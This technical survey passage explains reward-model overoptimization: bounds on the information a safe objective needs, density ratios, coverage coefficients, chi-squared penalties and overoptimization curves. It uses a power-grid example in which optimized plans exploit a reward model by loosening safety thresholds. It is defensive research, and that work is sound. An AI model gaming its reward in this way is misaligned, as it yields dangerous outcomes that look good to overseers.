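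The objection is more reassuring for some rare regions than for others. Emoji recipes resemble common harmful answers, so generalization helps the developers. But Region B plans resemble good plans because they are cheap, and the operators rewarded cheapness in the other 9,990 scenarios. "Cheaper is better" is the simplest rule that fits nearly all the data, so a network biased toward simple rules could easily learn it without any adversary. Ordinary training also produced the Pong player that repeated one volley indefinitely. So we should expect trained networks to be right about most rare outcomes, but one kind of outcome that they overrate is enough for an optimizer to exploit.

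Choosing $L$ is also difficult because Fluri and colleagues measure regret on the best-to-worst scale that Marklund and colleagues reject. In the invented world of the previous section, a future with a regret of 0.1 was already unrelated to anything people want, so proving that regret stays below 0.1 would be of little use there.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about human preferences a reward function must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. They approach the problem without mentioning training error or a rated distribution.

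In this model, a designer has a true reward $r^*$ that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends a message of $k$ bits about it, and the agent's proxy reward $\hat r$ depends on the true reward only through that message. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$, which measures in bits how much information the proxy carries about the true reward, can't exceed $k$. The message may consist of code, written principles or human ratings. A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons carry at most 10,000 bits, provided the choice of scenarios conveys nothing about people's preferences.

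The main theorem gives a minimum for this information. If the agent's expected true reward is at least a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One comes up heads with probability $V^\dagger$. The other's probability of heads is the primordial term, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, in which $\bar V$ is the average true reward that a capable agent gets by maximizing a reward unrelated to what people want, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward. This factor measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. With a threshold of 0.5 and a primordial term of 0.01, it is

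$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.3\text{ bits}.$$

The first factor depends on attainability, $p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)$, the chance that a capable agent trying to bring about outcome $o$ would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. If that outcome's attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The 10,000 grid comparisons could meet the requirement only if some outcome's attainability were at least about one in 4,300.

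### Why attainability multiplies the requirement

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy problem. In an endless list of outcomes, each one is independently safe with a small probability, say 1%. Each outcome also has a random label from 1 to 1,000,000. The environment picks one label, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent sees the label and chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

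The designer has to write the proxy without knowing the label. For the agent to reach a safe outcome half the time, the outcome the proxy ranks highest must be safe for about half of the million labels. For one label, raising the chance that this outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information about which outcomes are safe. Outcomes are safe or unsafe independently, so information about one label doesn't help with any other, and the requirements add up to 2.3 million bits. Perfecting some labels and neglecting the rest doesn't reduce the total, because the KL divergence is convex and an uneven split takes at least as much information on average.

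In the toy problem, policies chosen without any knowledge lead to safe outcomes more often than maximizing an arbitrary reward does. The paper gives the informal example of a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there if its controller is an untrained neural network. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images may instead rearrange the world into something nobody would want. The danger in this model comes from competence, so an agent that knows little about its environment can't do much harm.

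A second theorem covers the case described earlier, in which rewards generalize within known cells but not between them. Its formula is the same, except that it uses the attainability of a cell instead of a single outcome. Reaching any outcome in a cell is easier than reaching one exact outcome, so the requirement tends to be lower.

### A little optimization can still help

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Let $P_0$ be an even mixture of the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the true reward. The agent now chooses a mixture of policies $P$ to maximize

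$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where λ is the optimization pressure. This is the familiar penalized objective with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, applied to whole policies. However few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than the uninformed policies. The only condition is that those policies sometimes differ in true value.

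The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. At zero pressure, the agent follows $P_0$. As the pressure starts to rise, the expected true reward goes up because the noise cancels out on average and the small true component doesn't. At higher pressure, the agent begins to seek out the outcomes where the noise is largest.

The result guarantees that some combination of proxy and optimization pressure is helpful, but a developer who already has a reward model can't choose its errors. In the simplified grid, any optimization makes the blackout more likely because the model's error is tied to the danger. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting optimization also limits what the system can achieve.

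### Testing the premises

The paper argues that real requirements would be prohibitive. For an agent that writes and runs software, an outcome is a long record of requests, data and logs. The paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor grows very slowly as the primordial term shrinks. Lowering the term from 0.01 to one in a million raises the factor only from 2.3 bits to about 9. For the factor to reach one terabyte, the primordial term would have to be around one in $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$. That's possible if nearly all conceivable records are worthless noise, but the paper doesn't establish it. In less extreme cases, most of the requirement has to come from attainability.

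Attainability in turn depends on how far rewards generalize. The paper argues that generalization is unlikely to help much, and supports this with a special case in which the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments. The cell is then only as attainable as any single outcome in it, so generalization doesn't help. But if a cell contains a billion outcomes, and each is attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the rest, the agent can almost always reach the cell, and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3.

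Both cases are extreme. "The city has power all year" seems closer to the second, since a competent operator could bring it about in countless ways in almost any year. It is much less clear whether everything people care about divides into cells that broad. We can therefore get a firm answer from the theorem only if we already know how human preferences generalize, which also determined whether the small rated set in the previous section was enough.

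The proxy in the model is also fixed before the agent learns anything about its environment. Marklund and colleagues say this isn't the best way to build a system. People could give feedback as they watch the agent act, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn about preferences from the environment. In the toy problem, a designer who could wait until the label came up would need to send only about 2.3 bits. This is a reason to keep collecting ratings during training and after deployment, but that works only if someone can judge an outcome before the agent brings it about. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the theorem applies to a system that developers train, freeze and deploy, since such a system doesn't explicitly maximize any reward once it is in use.

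Developers usually build reward models for language from a network that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and fear. The paper's theorem counts every bit in the proxy regardless of its source, so the formula still applies, but the ratings may not have to supply most of the total. A total of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel stored as plain text. Pretraining could plausibly provide that much relevant information, though it couldn't provide millions of terabytes.

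Pretraining also undermines the proof's assumption that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the true reward. A pretrained network has already learned a lot about power grids, sensors and software. In the toy problem, if that knowledge narrowed the possible labels from a million to a thousand, the minimum would fall to about 2,300 bits.

A pretrained reward model can still be unsafe, because the theorem gives only a minimum amount of information, and a proxy can exceed that minimum while containing the wrong information. Knowledge in the network also has to affect the score. A network trained on engineering manuals may well represent the fact that loosened safety thresholds cause blackouts. But if the thresholds were intact in all ten million rated comparisons, those ratings did not train the network to use that fact when it scores a plan.

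## Comparing rated outcomes with the outcomes an optimizer reaches

The theorems in the previous section must allow for any reward model that fits the ratings. Engineers who have already optimized a policy can ask a narrower question about how well the ratings cover the outcomes that policy produces. They can partly answer this without knowing the true reward, by comparing how often an outcome occurs under the policy and in the rated set.

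### Density ratios in the grid example

The density ratio of an outcome $y$ is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the optimized policy and $\mu(y)$ its probability under the rated distribution. In the grid example, region B plans made up 0.1% of the rated scenarios and 50% of the optimized policy's plans, so their ratio is 500. For region A plans, the ratio is 0.5/0.999, or about 0.5.

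Engineers can reduce these ratios to one number by taking the largest, which is 500 here. Mean squared error on the policy's plans can be at most 500 times the mean squared error on the rated set. Or they can take the average ratio over the plans the policy produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = 0.5 \times 500 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 250.$$

This average is one plus the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It limits the average size of a reward model's error $e$ on the policy's plans:

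$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}.$$

The "cheaper is better" rule was off by 3 points in region B and exactly right in region A, which gave a root-mean-square error of 0.095 on the rated set. Multiplying this error by the square root of 250 gives a bound of 1.5 points. In the grid example, the bound equals the true average error on the policy's plans, because half of them are off by 3 points.

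The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the average ratio. It is roughly the number of ratings of the policy's own plans that would be as informative about the policy's average rating as the whole reweighted set. For the grid, it is 10,000/250, or 40. Even 40 overstates how well the ratings cover region B, which contains half the policy's plans but only ten of the ratings.

### What an average logarithm hides

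The KL divergence for the same policy is

$$0.5\ln 500 + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx 2.8 \text{ nats},$$

which would not alarm anyone. Best-of-n with 42 candidates has the same KL divergence from its starting policy. But best-of-42 can't make any output more than 42 times as likely as before, and its average ratio is about 21. If the rated plans came from the starting policy, that leaves an effective sample size of about 470. Best-of-42 would propose a region B plan 4% of the time, while the reinforcement learning policy with the same KL divergence does so 50% of the time.

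The logarithm in KL divergence causes this, and it also made the KL penalty weak against rare plans. If region B had made up one in a million rated plans, the average ratio would be about 250,000 and the effective sample size less than a twentieth of one rating, but KL divergence would rise only from 2.8 to 6.2 nats. KL still works for measuring how far optimization has gone, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton use it, but it is a poor measure of whether ratings are sparse in the region the policy has reached.

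The average ratio is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a large KL divergence guarantees a large average ratio. At 2.8 nats, it guarantees only that the average is 16 or more. Engineers can therefore treat a high KL divergence as a warning about raw density ratios, but they shouldn't take a low one as reassurance.

### Counting only the differences that affect the reward

Raw density ratios also count differences that don't matter. Suppose every rated grid plan was in English and the policy writes in French. Each of its plans then has an infinite density ratio, even though the change of language is harmless if the reward model uses only costs and reserves.

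The coverage coefficient that Zhan and colleagues define avoids this by starting from the reward models instead of the outcomes. For a candidate reward model $r$, let

$$\Delta_r(i,j) = (r^*_i - r^*_j) - (r_i - r_j)$$

be its error in judging how much better outcome $i$ is than outcome $j$. The coefficient for a policy $\pi$, compared with a reference distribution $\nu$, is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\pi,\,j\sim\nu}[\Delta_r(i,j)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim\mu}[\Delta_r(i,j)^2]}}\right\}.$$

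The numerator is the average error when $r$ compares the policy's outcomes with the reference outcomes, and the denominator is the typical error on rated pairs. The supremum picks out the model in the class $\mathcal{G}$ whose error grows most from the ratings to the policy. Every model in the class gives the same score to two plans that differ only in language, so language has no effect on $C$.

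Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, money saved and spare capacity, and that within rated pairs each typically differs by one unit, independently of the other. If a policy's plans save on average 2 units more than the reference plans and have 1 unit less spare capacity, the policy's coefficient is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}$, or about 2.2. Now suppose that the two plans in a rated pair typically differ by only 0.01 units of spare capacity. The coefficient becomes $\sqrt{2^2 + (1/0.01)^2}$, or about 100. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so the engineers would need about 2,000 times as many. If spare capacity never differed within a pair, the coefficient would be infinite.

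Zhan and colleagues designed the coefficient for a policy that developers hope to match, so it measures how much a reward model might underrate that policy. Someone auditing an optimized policy should worry about overrating instead, and would reverse the sign of the numerator. If the reward model is a weighted sum with unrestricted weights, reversing the sign doesn't change the coefficient.

Choosing $\mathcal{G}$ is harder. For a neural network, the class contains every function its parameters can produce, and nobody knows how to compute the supremum. Training several networks and looking for disagreement is easier, but it samples only a few members of the class and doesn't find the worst one. The coefficient is easy to compute for a narrow class, but it is reliable only if the realizability assumption holds. For example, the French plans are safe only if language doesn't matter to the people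 who have to carry them out.

### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

If the average ratio determines how far reward errors can grow, it would make sense to penalize that ratio during optimization. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for doing so and prove that the usual KL penalty is too weak. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty by changing one line of DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons.

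With the KL penalty alone, the formula for the best policy amounts to $\ln w = (r - Z)/\beta$, where $Z$ is a constant. With both penalties, it becomes

$$w + \ln w = \frac{r - Z}{\beta}.$$

For large ratios, the $w$ on the left dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, ratios can reach about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, under the KL penalty. Under the mixed penalty, the maximum is about 11, to within a constant factor.

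In the grid example, region B plans scored 0.69 points above region A plans, and optimization raised their share from 0.1% to 50%. With the mixed penalty and the same β, their share rises only to 0.6%. That is a large improvement, but the policy still proposes these dangerous plans about six times as often as it did before optimization.

Huang and colleagues address the objection that the engineers could have used a larger β with the ordinary penalty. Their example has four possible responses and $n$ comparisons. Response $a_0$ has a true reward of 0.5, and the starting policy gives it half the time. Responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ each have a starting probability of $1/(2n)$, and $a_3$ has the rest. One of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has a true reward of 1, while the other and $a_3$ have a reward of 0. With $n = 1{,}000$, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. In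 that case, the data can't show which of the two is good, and the reward model may rate the wrong one higher.

Suppose it does, and β is 0.05. The KL-penalized policy then gives the worthless response 96% of the time. The policy with the mixed penalty gives it 0.5% of the time, and over 99% of the time gives $a_0$, the moderately good response that raters had seen many times. Neither policy finds the best response, which couldn't have been identified from the data.

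The KL penalty does work in this instance if β is larger. With β at about 0.14, the resulting policy gives $a_0$ 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate problem in which every choice of β fails, because any β small enough to allow improvement also allows overoptimization.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO, like the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, can do nearly as well as any policy the ratings cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to that policy's average ratio, while the number DPO needs can grow with the highest average ratio of any policy in the class. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and the bound on regret contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. They also prove that no algorithm can offer the same kind of guarantee for general preferences that don't reduce to a single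 score. β is also hard to choose, because its best value depends on the true reward and on how well the ratings cover the policies worth matching, and developers know neither.

Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty is limited because it measures departure from a reference policy. If the rated responses came from a different source, developers have to estimate the ratio between a response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under that source.

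### Exact ratios from a known generator

The comparison is simplest when all the rated responses came from one language model that the developers still have. They generate responses from the optimized policy and add up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under that policy. They then compute the same sum for the same responses under the model that generated the rated set, using the sampling settings from when they collected the data, and subtract it from the first. The average difference estimates the KL divergence, and the average of the exponentiated differences estimates the average probability ratio. If several known models contributed rated responses, the denominator of the ratio is the average of the probabilities those models assign to the response, weighted by each model's share of the rated set.

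Text written by people has no known probability, so this method can't handle rated sets that contain it. The method also doesn't account for a change in the prompts unless developers estimate that change separately. Even with the right models, the average ratio is hard to estimate by sampling. A response with a ratio of a billion that the policy gives once in 10,000 tries adds 100,000 to the average, but a test with 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of missing it.

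The probability ratios for real language models can be very large. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite a training run by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the trained policy and its starting point exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. They also considered a developer who trains a smaller model on responses collected from a larger one. They measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the 7-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model on 15,000 prompts. That divergence implies an average ratio of at least $10^{198}$, whichever direction they measured it in.

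Ratios this large arise because the ratios for individual tokens multiply over a response. If each of 250 tokens becomes 10.5% more likely, the whole response becomes about $e^{25}$ times as likely. Zhan and colleagues give a formal example in which the largest ratio at any one step is $C$ and the largest ratio over $H$ steps is $C^H$. They also prove that small per-step ratios aren't enough to guarantee learning a good policy when people compare whole trajectories. In the worst case, even with a per-step ratio of 2, no algorithm is guaranteed to come close to the best policy, however many comparisons it has.

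Ye and colleagues conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and that developers are unlikely to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset. They may be right, but these figures don't establish it, because the ratio between two models can be extremely large even when they give the same advice in different words. A coefficient that ignores wording could still be modest.

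One response is to compute ratios over groups of outcomes instead of exact texts, as the grid example does with its two regions. Grouping can only lower the average ratio, so the ratios are useful only if the groups separate outcomes that the reward model might confuse. If the engineers had sorted plans by season, every ratio might have been 1.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

When nobody knows the probabilities, developers can train a classifier to distinguish rated outcomes from policy-generated ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an outcome a probability $p$ of coming from the policy, the estimated ratio is $p/(1-p)$. In the grid example, an ideal classifier would give region B plans a probability of 99.8%, for a ratio of about 500, and region A plans a probability of 33%, for a ratio of about 0.5.

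Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, builds a deployment check around this method. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees that a learned policy is, with high probability, close to the best one. The check goes through these steps at each stage of a task:

1. Train a classifier to tell the dataset from the policy's outcomes, and convert its probabilities to ratios.
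2. Cap the ratios at a chosen maximum so that a few extreme values don't dominate.
3. Compute the effective sample size and the 99th percentile of the ratios across the dataset.
4. Compute leverage scores, which show how much each data point stands alone in its direction of feature space.

The data pass if the effective sample size is at least 200, the 99th percentile of the ratios is at most 30 and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5. Steier describes these limits as practical defaults without a sharp theoretical basis. The survey illustrates them with a 10-by-10 grid, where a random policy supplied 5,000 episodes of data. The data failed all three tests for a trained policy, with an effective sample size of 74, a 99th percentile ratio of 115 and a 95th percentile leverage score of 0.81. After 200 more episodes were collected near the trained policy's paths, the figures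 were 312, 21 and 0.42, and the data passed.

The power-grid example shows how such a check can miss a rare disaster. Only one rated plan in a thousand is in region B, so the 99th percentile of the ratios is 0.5, far below the limit. The effective sample size of 40 should still fail, but if the engineers cap ratios at 100, it rises to about 350 and passes. The leverage scores also pass if the only features are the two regions, because all ten B plans share the same direction. Steier separately advises against deployment when the estimated coverage coefficient exceeds 100 or the ratios have heavy tails, and that advice would catch region B if the engineers looked at the uncapped ratios. They should also look at the largest ratio, which the algorithm computes but leaves out of the pass rule.

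Leverage scores have a further gap. Steier computes them for points in the dataset, and a feature that never varies in the dataset has no unusual points to reveal it. Ten million rated plans with intact safety thresholds would look fine. Engineers can fix this by computing the score for the policy's plans against the rated data:

$$x^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x,$$

where $x$ contains the features of a plan that the policy produced, each row of $X$ contains those of a rated plan, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For a reward model trained on comparisons, $x$ and the rows of $X$ should be differences between two plans. The score is then very large for a difference in a feature that never differed within a rated pair. This is close to the coefficient for weighted sums described earlier, computed one pair at a time.

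A classifier can also overstate or understate the difference between the two sets. If it picks up on a harmless change in formatting, it will separate them almost perfectly and produce huge ratios everywhere. The policy's plans will look like the rated ones to a classifier whose inputs leave out spare capacity. Testing the classifier on outcomes it wasn't trained on guards against overfitting but doesn't make up for a missing feature. Estimates are also unreliable for regions with only ten rated examples or none. Steier lists confidence intervals for these coverage estimates as an open problem.

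### Distances and rarity scores

Developers can also compare outcomes without estimating probabilities. A neural network converts each outcome into a list of numbers, and developers measure the distance from each policy outcome to the nearest rated one. They measure the same distance for a batch of rated outcomes they set aside, using the remaining rated outcomes. If the policy's outcomes are much farther away, the reward model is extrapolating.

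A nearest-neighbor test needs a feature space in which nearby outcomes have similar true rewards. A network trained to represent text might put two grid plans close together because their wording is almost identical, even though only one keeps a reserve. The test can also miss regions that have only a few rated plans. Every region B plan that the policy proposes might be close to one of the ten rated B plans. Measuring the distance to the fiftieth-nearest rated plan would help, since that plan would have to be outside region B.

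A simpler method trains a density model on the rated outcomes alone and flags any outcome with a low probability, but it can fail even if the density model is perfect. Suppose nearly all the rated replies in a dataset are about 200 tokens long, and a typical token has a probability of 0.3. Any particular reply of that kind has a probability of about $10^{-105}$. Suppose also that one rated reply in a million is the single word "Approved". A policy that always answers "Approved" then produces a reply $10^{99}$ times as probable as an ordinary rated one, so the method does not flag it. The density ratio does reveal the problem, because the reply is a million times as probable under the policy as in the rated data. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the reply would fix this case, but a long reply that repeats one predictable phrase could still score as highly probable.

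For continuous quantities, the density also depends on the scale used. Suppose the density of rated plans is 1 at a reserve of 10% and 2 at a reserve of 0.1%, so thin reserves look twice as common as comfortable ones. If the engineers record the logarithm of the reserve instead, each density is multiplied by the reserve itself, giving 0.1 and 0.002, and thin reserves look fifty times rarer even though the plans are the same. The ratio of the policy's density to the rated density at the same reserve doesn't change, because both are multiplied by the same factor. A low density of rated plans therefore doesn't show on its own that a plan is unfamiliar, and developers need samples from the policy to compare with the rated ones.

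### Running the optimizer first

A density comparison needs samples from an optimized policy, so someone must first run a trial optimization, and a trial that optimizes less than the deployed system will can be badly misleading. With best-of-16, the grid system proposes a region B plan 1.6% of the time, which gives an average density ratio of about 1.2 and an effective sample size of about 8,200 out of 10,000. If the engineers approve the reward model on that basis and deploy best-of-693, the effective sample size falls to about 40.

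The trial should therefore use the same kind of optimizer as the deployed system, with the same reward model and penalty, and apply at least as much optimization. That amount includes any later selection, such as when a user generates many plans and keeps the one with the best score. Developers should also save the policy at several points during the run, because a strong optimizer may pass through one badly rated region on its way to another, and the deployed system could stop in the first. At each point, they need enough samples to see rare outcomes. For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand outcome at least once, they need about 3,000 samples. When the policy takes actions instead of proposing plans, the trial has to run in a simulator, and the comparison covers only outcomes that the simulator can produce.

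Once developers have a trial policy, they can have people rate its outcomes. If the engineers collect 10,000 new ratings from the optimized grid policy, about 5,000 will concern region B instead of ten. Ye and colleagues tested repeated collection on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a preference model in place of people. In each of three rounds, they collected new comparisons and retrained the preference model. The final policy beat the best policy trained on a fixed dataset in 78% of comparisons, but that figure is hard to interpret because the judge was the same model that had supplied the training labels. On a separate set of prompts with GPT-4 as judge, the iterative policy beat GPT-4's own answers 17.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-dataset policy. The iterative method also chose from four responses per prompt instead of two, so better coverage may not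 account for the whole gain.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a gain from rating samples from the updated policy. In their model, each round of ratings narrows down where the ideal policy could be, and the updated policy lies closer to it. Samples from the updated policy therefore cover the ideal one better, which makes the next round more informative. To reach an accuracy of ε, a learner that samples only from the starting policy needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient based on features. A learner that samples from its current policy needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the size of the policy's parameters. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and leaving out constants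 and other logarithmic factors, the first learner needs 10 million comparisons and the second needs 160,000.

Both learners still need roughly $C$ comparisons before they make any progress, so fresh sampling doesn't remove the delay caused by a very bad starting point. The proof also assumes that the policy depends on a known list of features in a simple way and that the feedback follows the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if raters consistently misjudge some outcomes, the policy converges to what the raters prefer. The outcomes of the last update also go unrated unless developers collect another batch of ratings before release.

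Kim and colleagues also propose a way to reduce dependence on the starting policy. Half the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a fixed set that the developers choose in advance, so that every direction in feature space gets enough variation. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on $C$. For the grid, developers using this design would pair plans that keep the safety thresholds intact with plans that loosen them, even if no policy had yet proposed loosening them. But they could do this only if someone had listed the thresholds as features.

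## Reward-overoptimization curves

A density comparison can show that a policy has moved to outcomes with few ratings, but not whether the reward model is wrong about those outcomes. To find out, developers need a better judge than the reward model. A reward-overoptimization curve plots such a judge's scores at many points as optimization increases. It shows how far developers can optimize a policy against a reward model before the policy's outputs get worse.

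### How to make a curve

Judging thousands of outputs at every point would take a lot of human time, so researchers usually put a larger reward model in place of people. Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022:

1. Take a large reward model trained on human preferences and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold judge.
2. Generate pairs of responses with a language model, and mark the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
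3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels.
4. Optimize a policy against the proxy, a little at first and then harder.
5. Score the outputs at each stage with both models, and plot the two averages against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The gold judge had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers labeled 100,000 pairs and kept 10% for testing. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

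As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score well, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Both depend on the proxy and the optimizer.

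The researchers found these formulas by trial and error. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula passed a weaker test. When fitted to the early part of each curve, it also matched the later part, which the researchers had already seen. It can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

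### One curve in numbers

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n is $d - 0.2d^2$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Best-of-n sampling with a hundred candidates gives 94% of the possible gain. After the peak, the gain declines slowly, and losing all of it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates. Sampling that many is impractical, so best-of-n is a poor way to find out how bad a policy could get, and reinforcement learning can optimize further.

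With the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats when β is 0.5 and at 20 nats when β is 0.4. A developer who has measured only the rising part of a curve could easily misjudge where the peak is.

The KL divergence at which the gold score peaks for one optimizer isn't a safe limit for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

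Even for best-of-n alone, the horizontal axis can overstate the divergence from the starting policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the usual formula for this divergence as an upper bound, and the true value can be much lower when outputs repeat. If the starting policy answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however many candidates the system draws.

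Gao and colleagues also found that with larger proxy reward models, gold scores were higher and began to decline later. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence and worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss per comparison only from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons than smaller ones to do clearly better than guessing, but this contradicted some of the researchers' other internal results, so it may be specific to this experiment.

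### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also occurs with DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 was the gold judge, and the gold score was how often it preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest model showed little or no decline with one of the methods, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

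The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula describes the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to poor coverage, which they illustrate with a small example. There are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons. In one, the rater preferred the first response to the second, and in the other, the rater preferred the second to the first. If all three responses start out equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest for any policy that makes the first two equally likely. This includes a policy that gives each of them 50% probability, but also one that gives each of them 0.5% and the unrated third response 99%.

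Neither loss nor accuracy on comparisons predicted policy quality. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and win rate. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a similar result for reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. On validation tests, these models beat reward models that only give an answer, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy optimizes against them.

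### How little ten times more data buys

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the curve but couldn't find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. If developers have $M$ comparisons and let the policy move at most $K$ nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

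$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The best of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean when $m$ is large. A policy that can move $K$ nats can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which only about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so the policy can't do better than the best of these $2pM$. Its average score is therefore at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, where $m$ is the smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$.

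If $p$ is 1%, the limit from the data is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 100,000, an increase of about 20%. Doubling the original limit would take around 80 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues suggest that developers increase the KL budget in line with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify an extra 2.3 nats, or about ten times as many candidates in best-of-n. Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, so developers can use the rule to decide how much to raise a budget but not where to set it initially.

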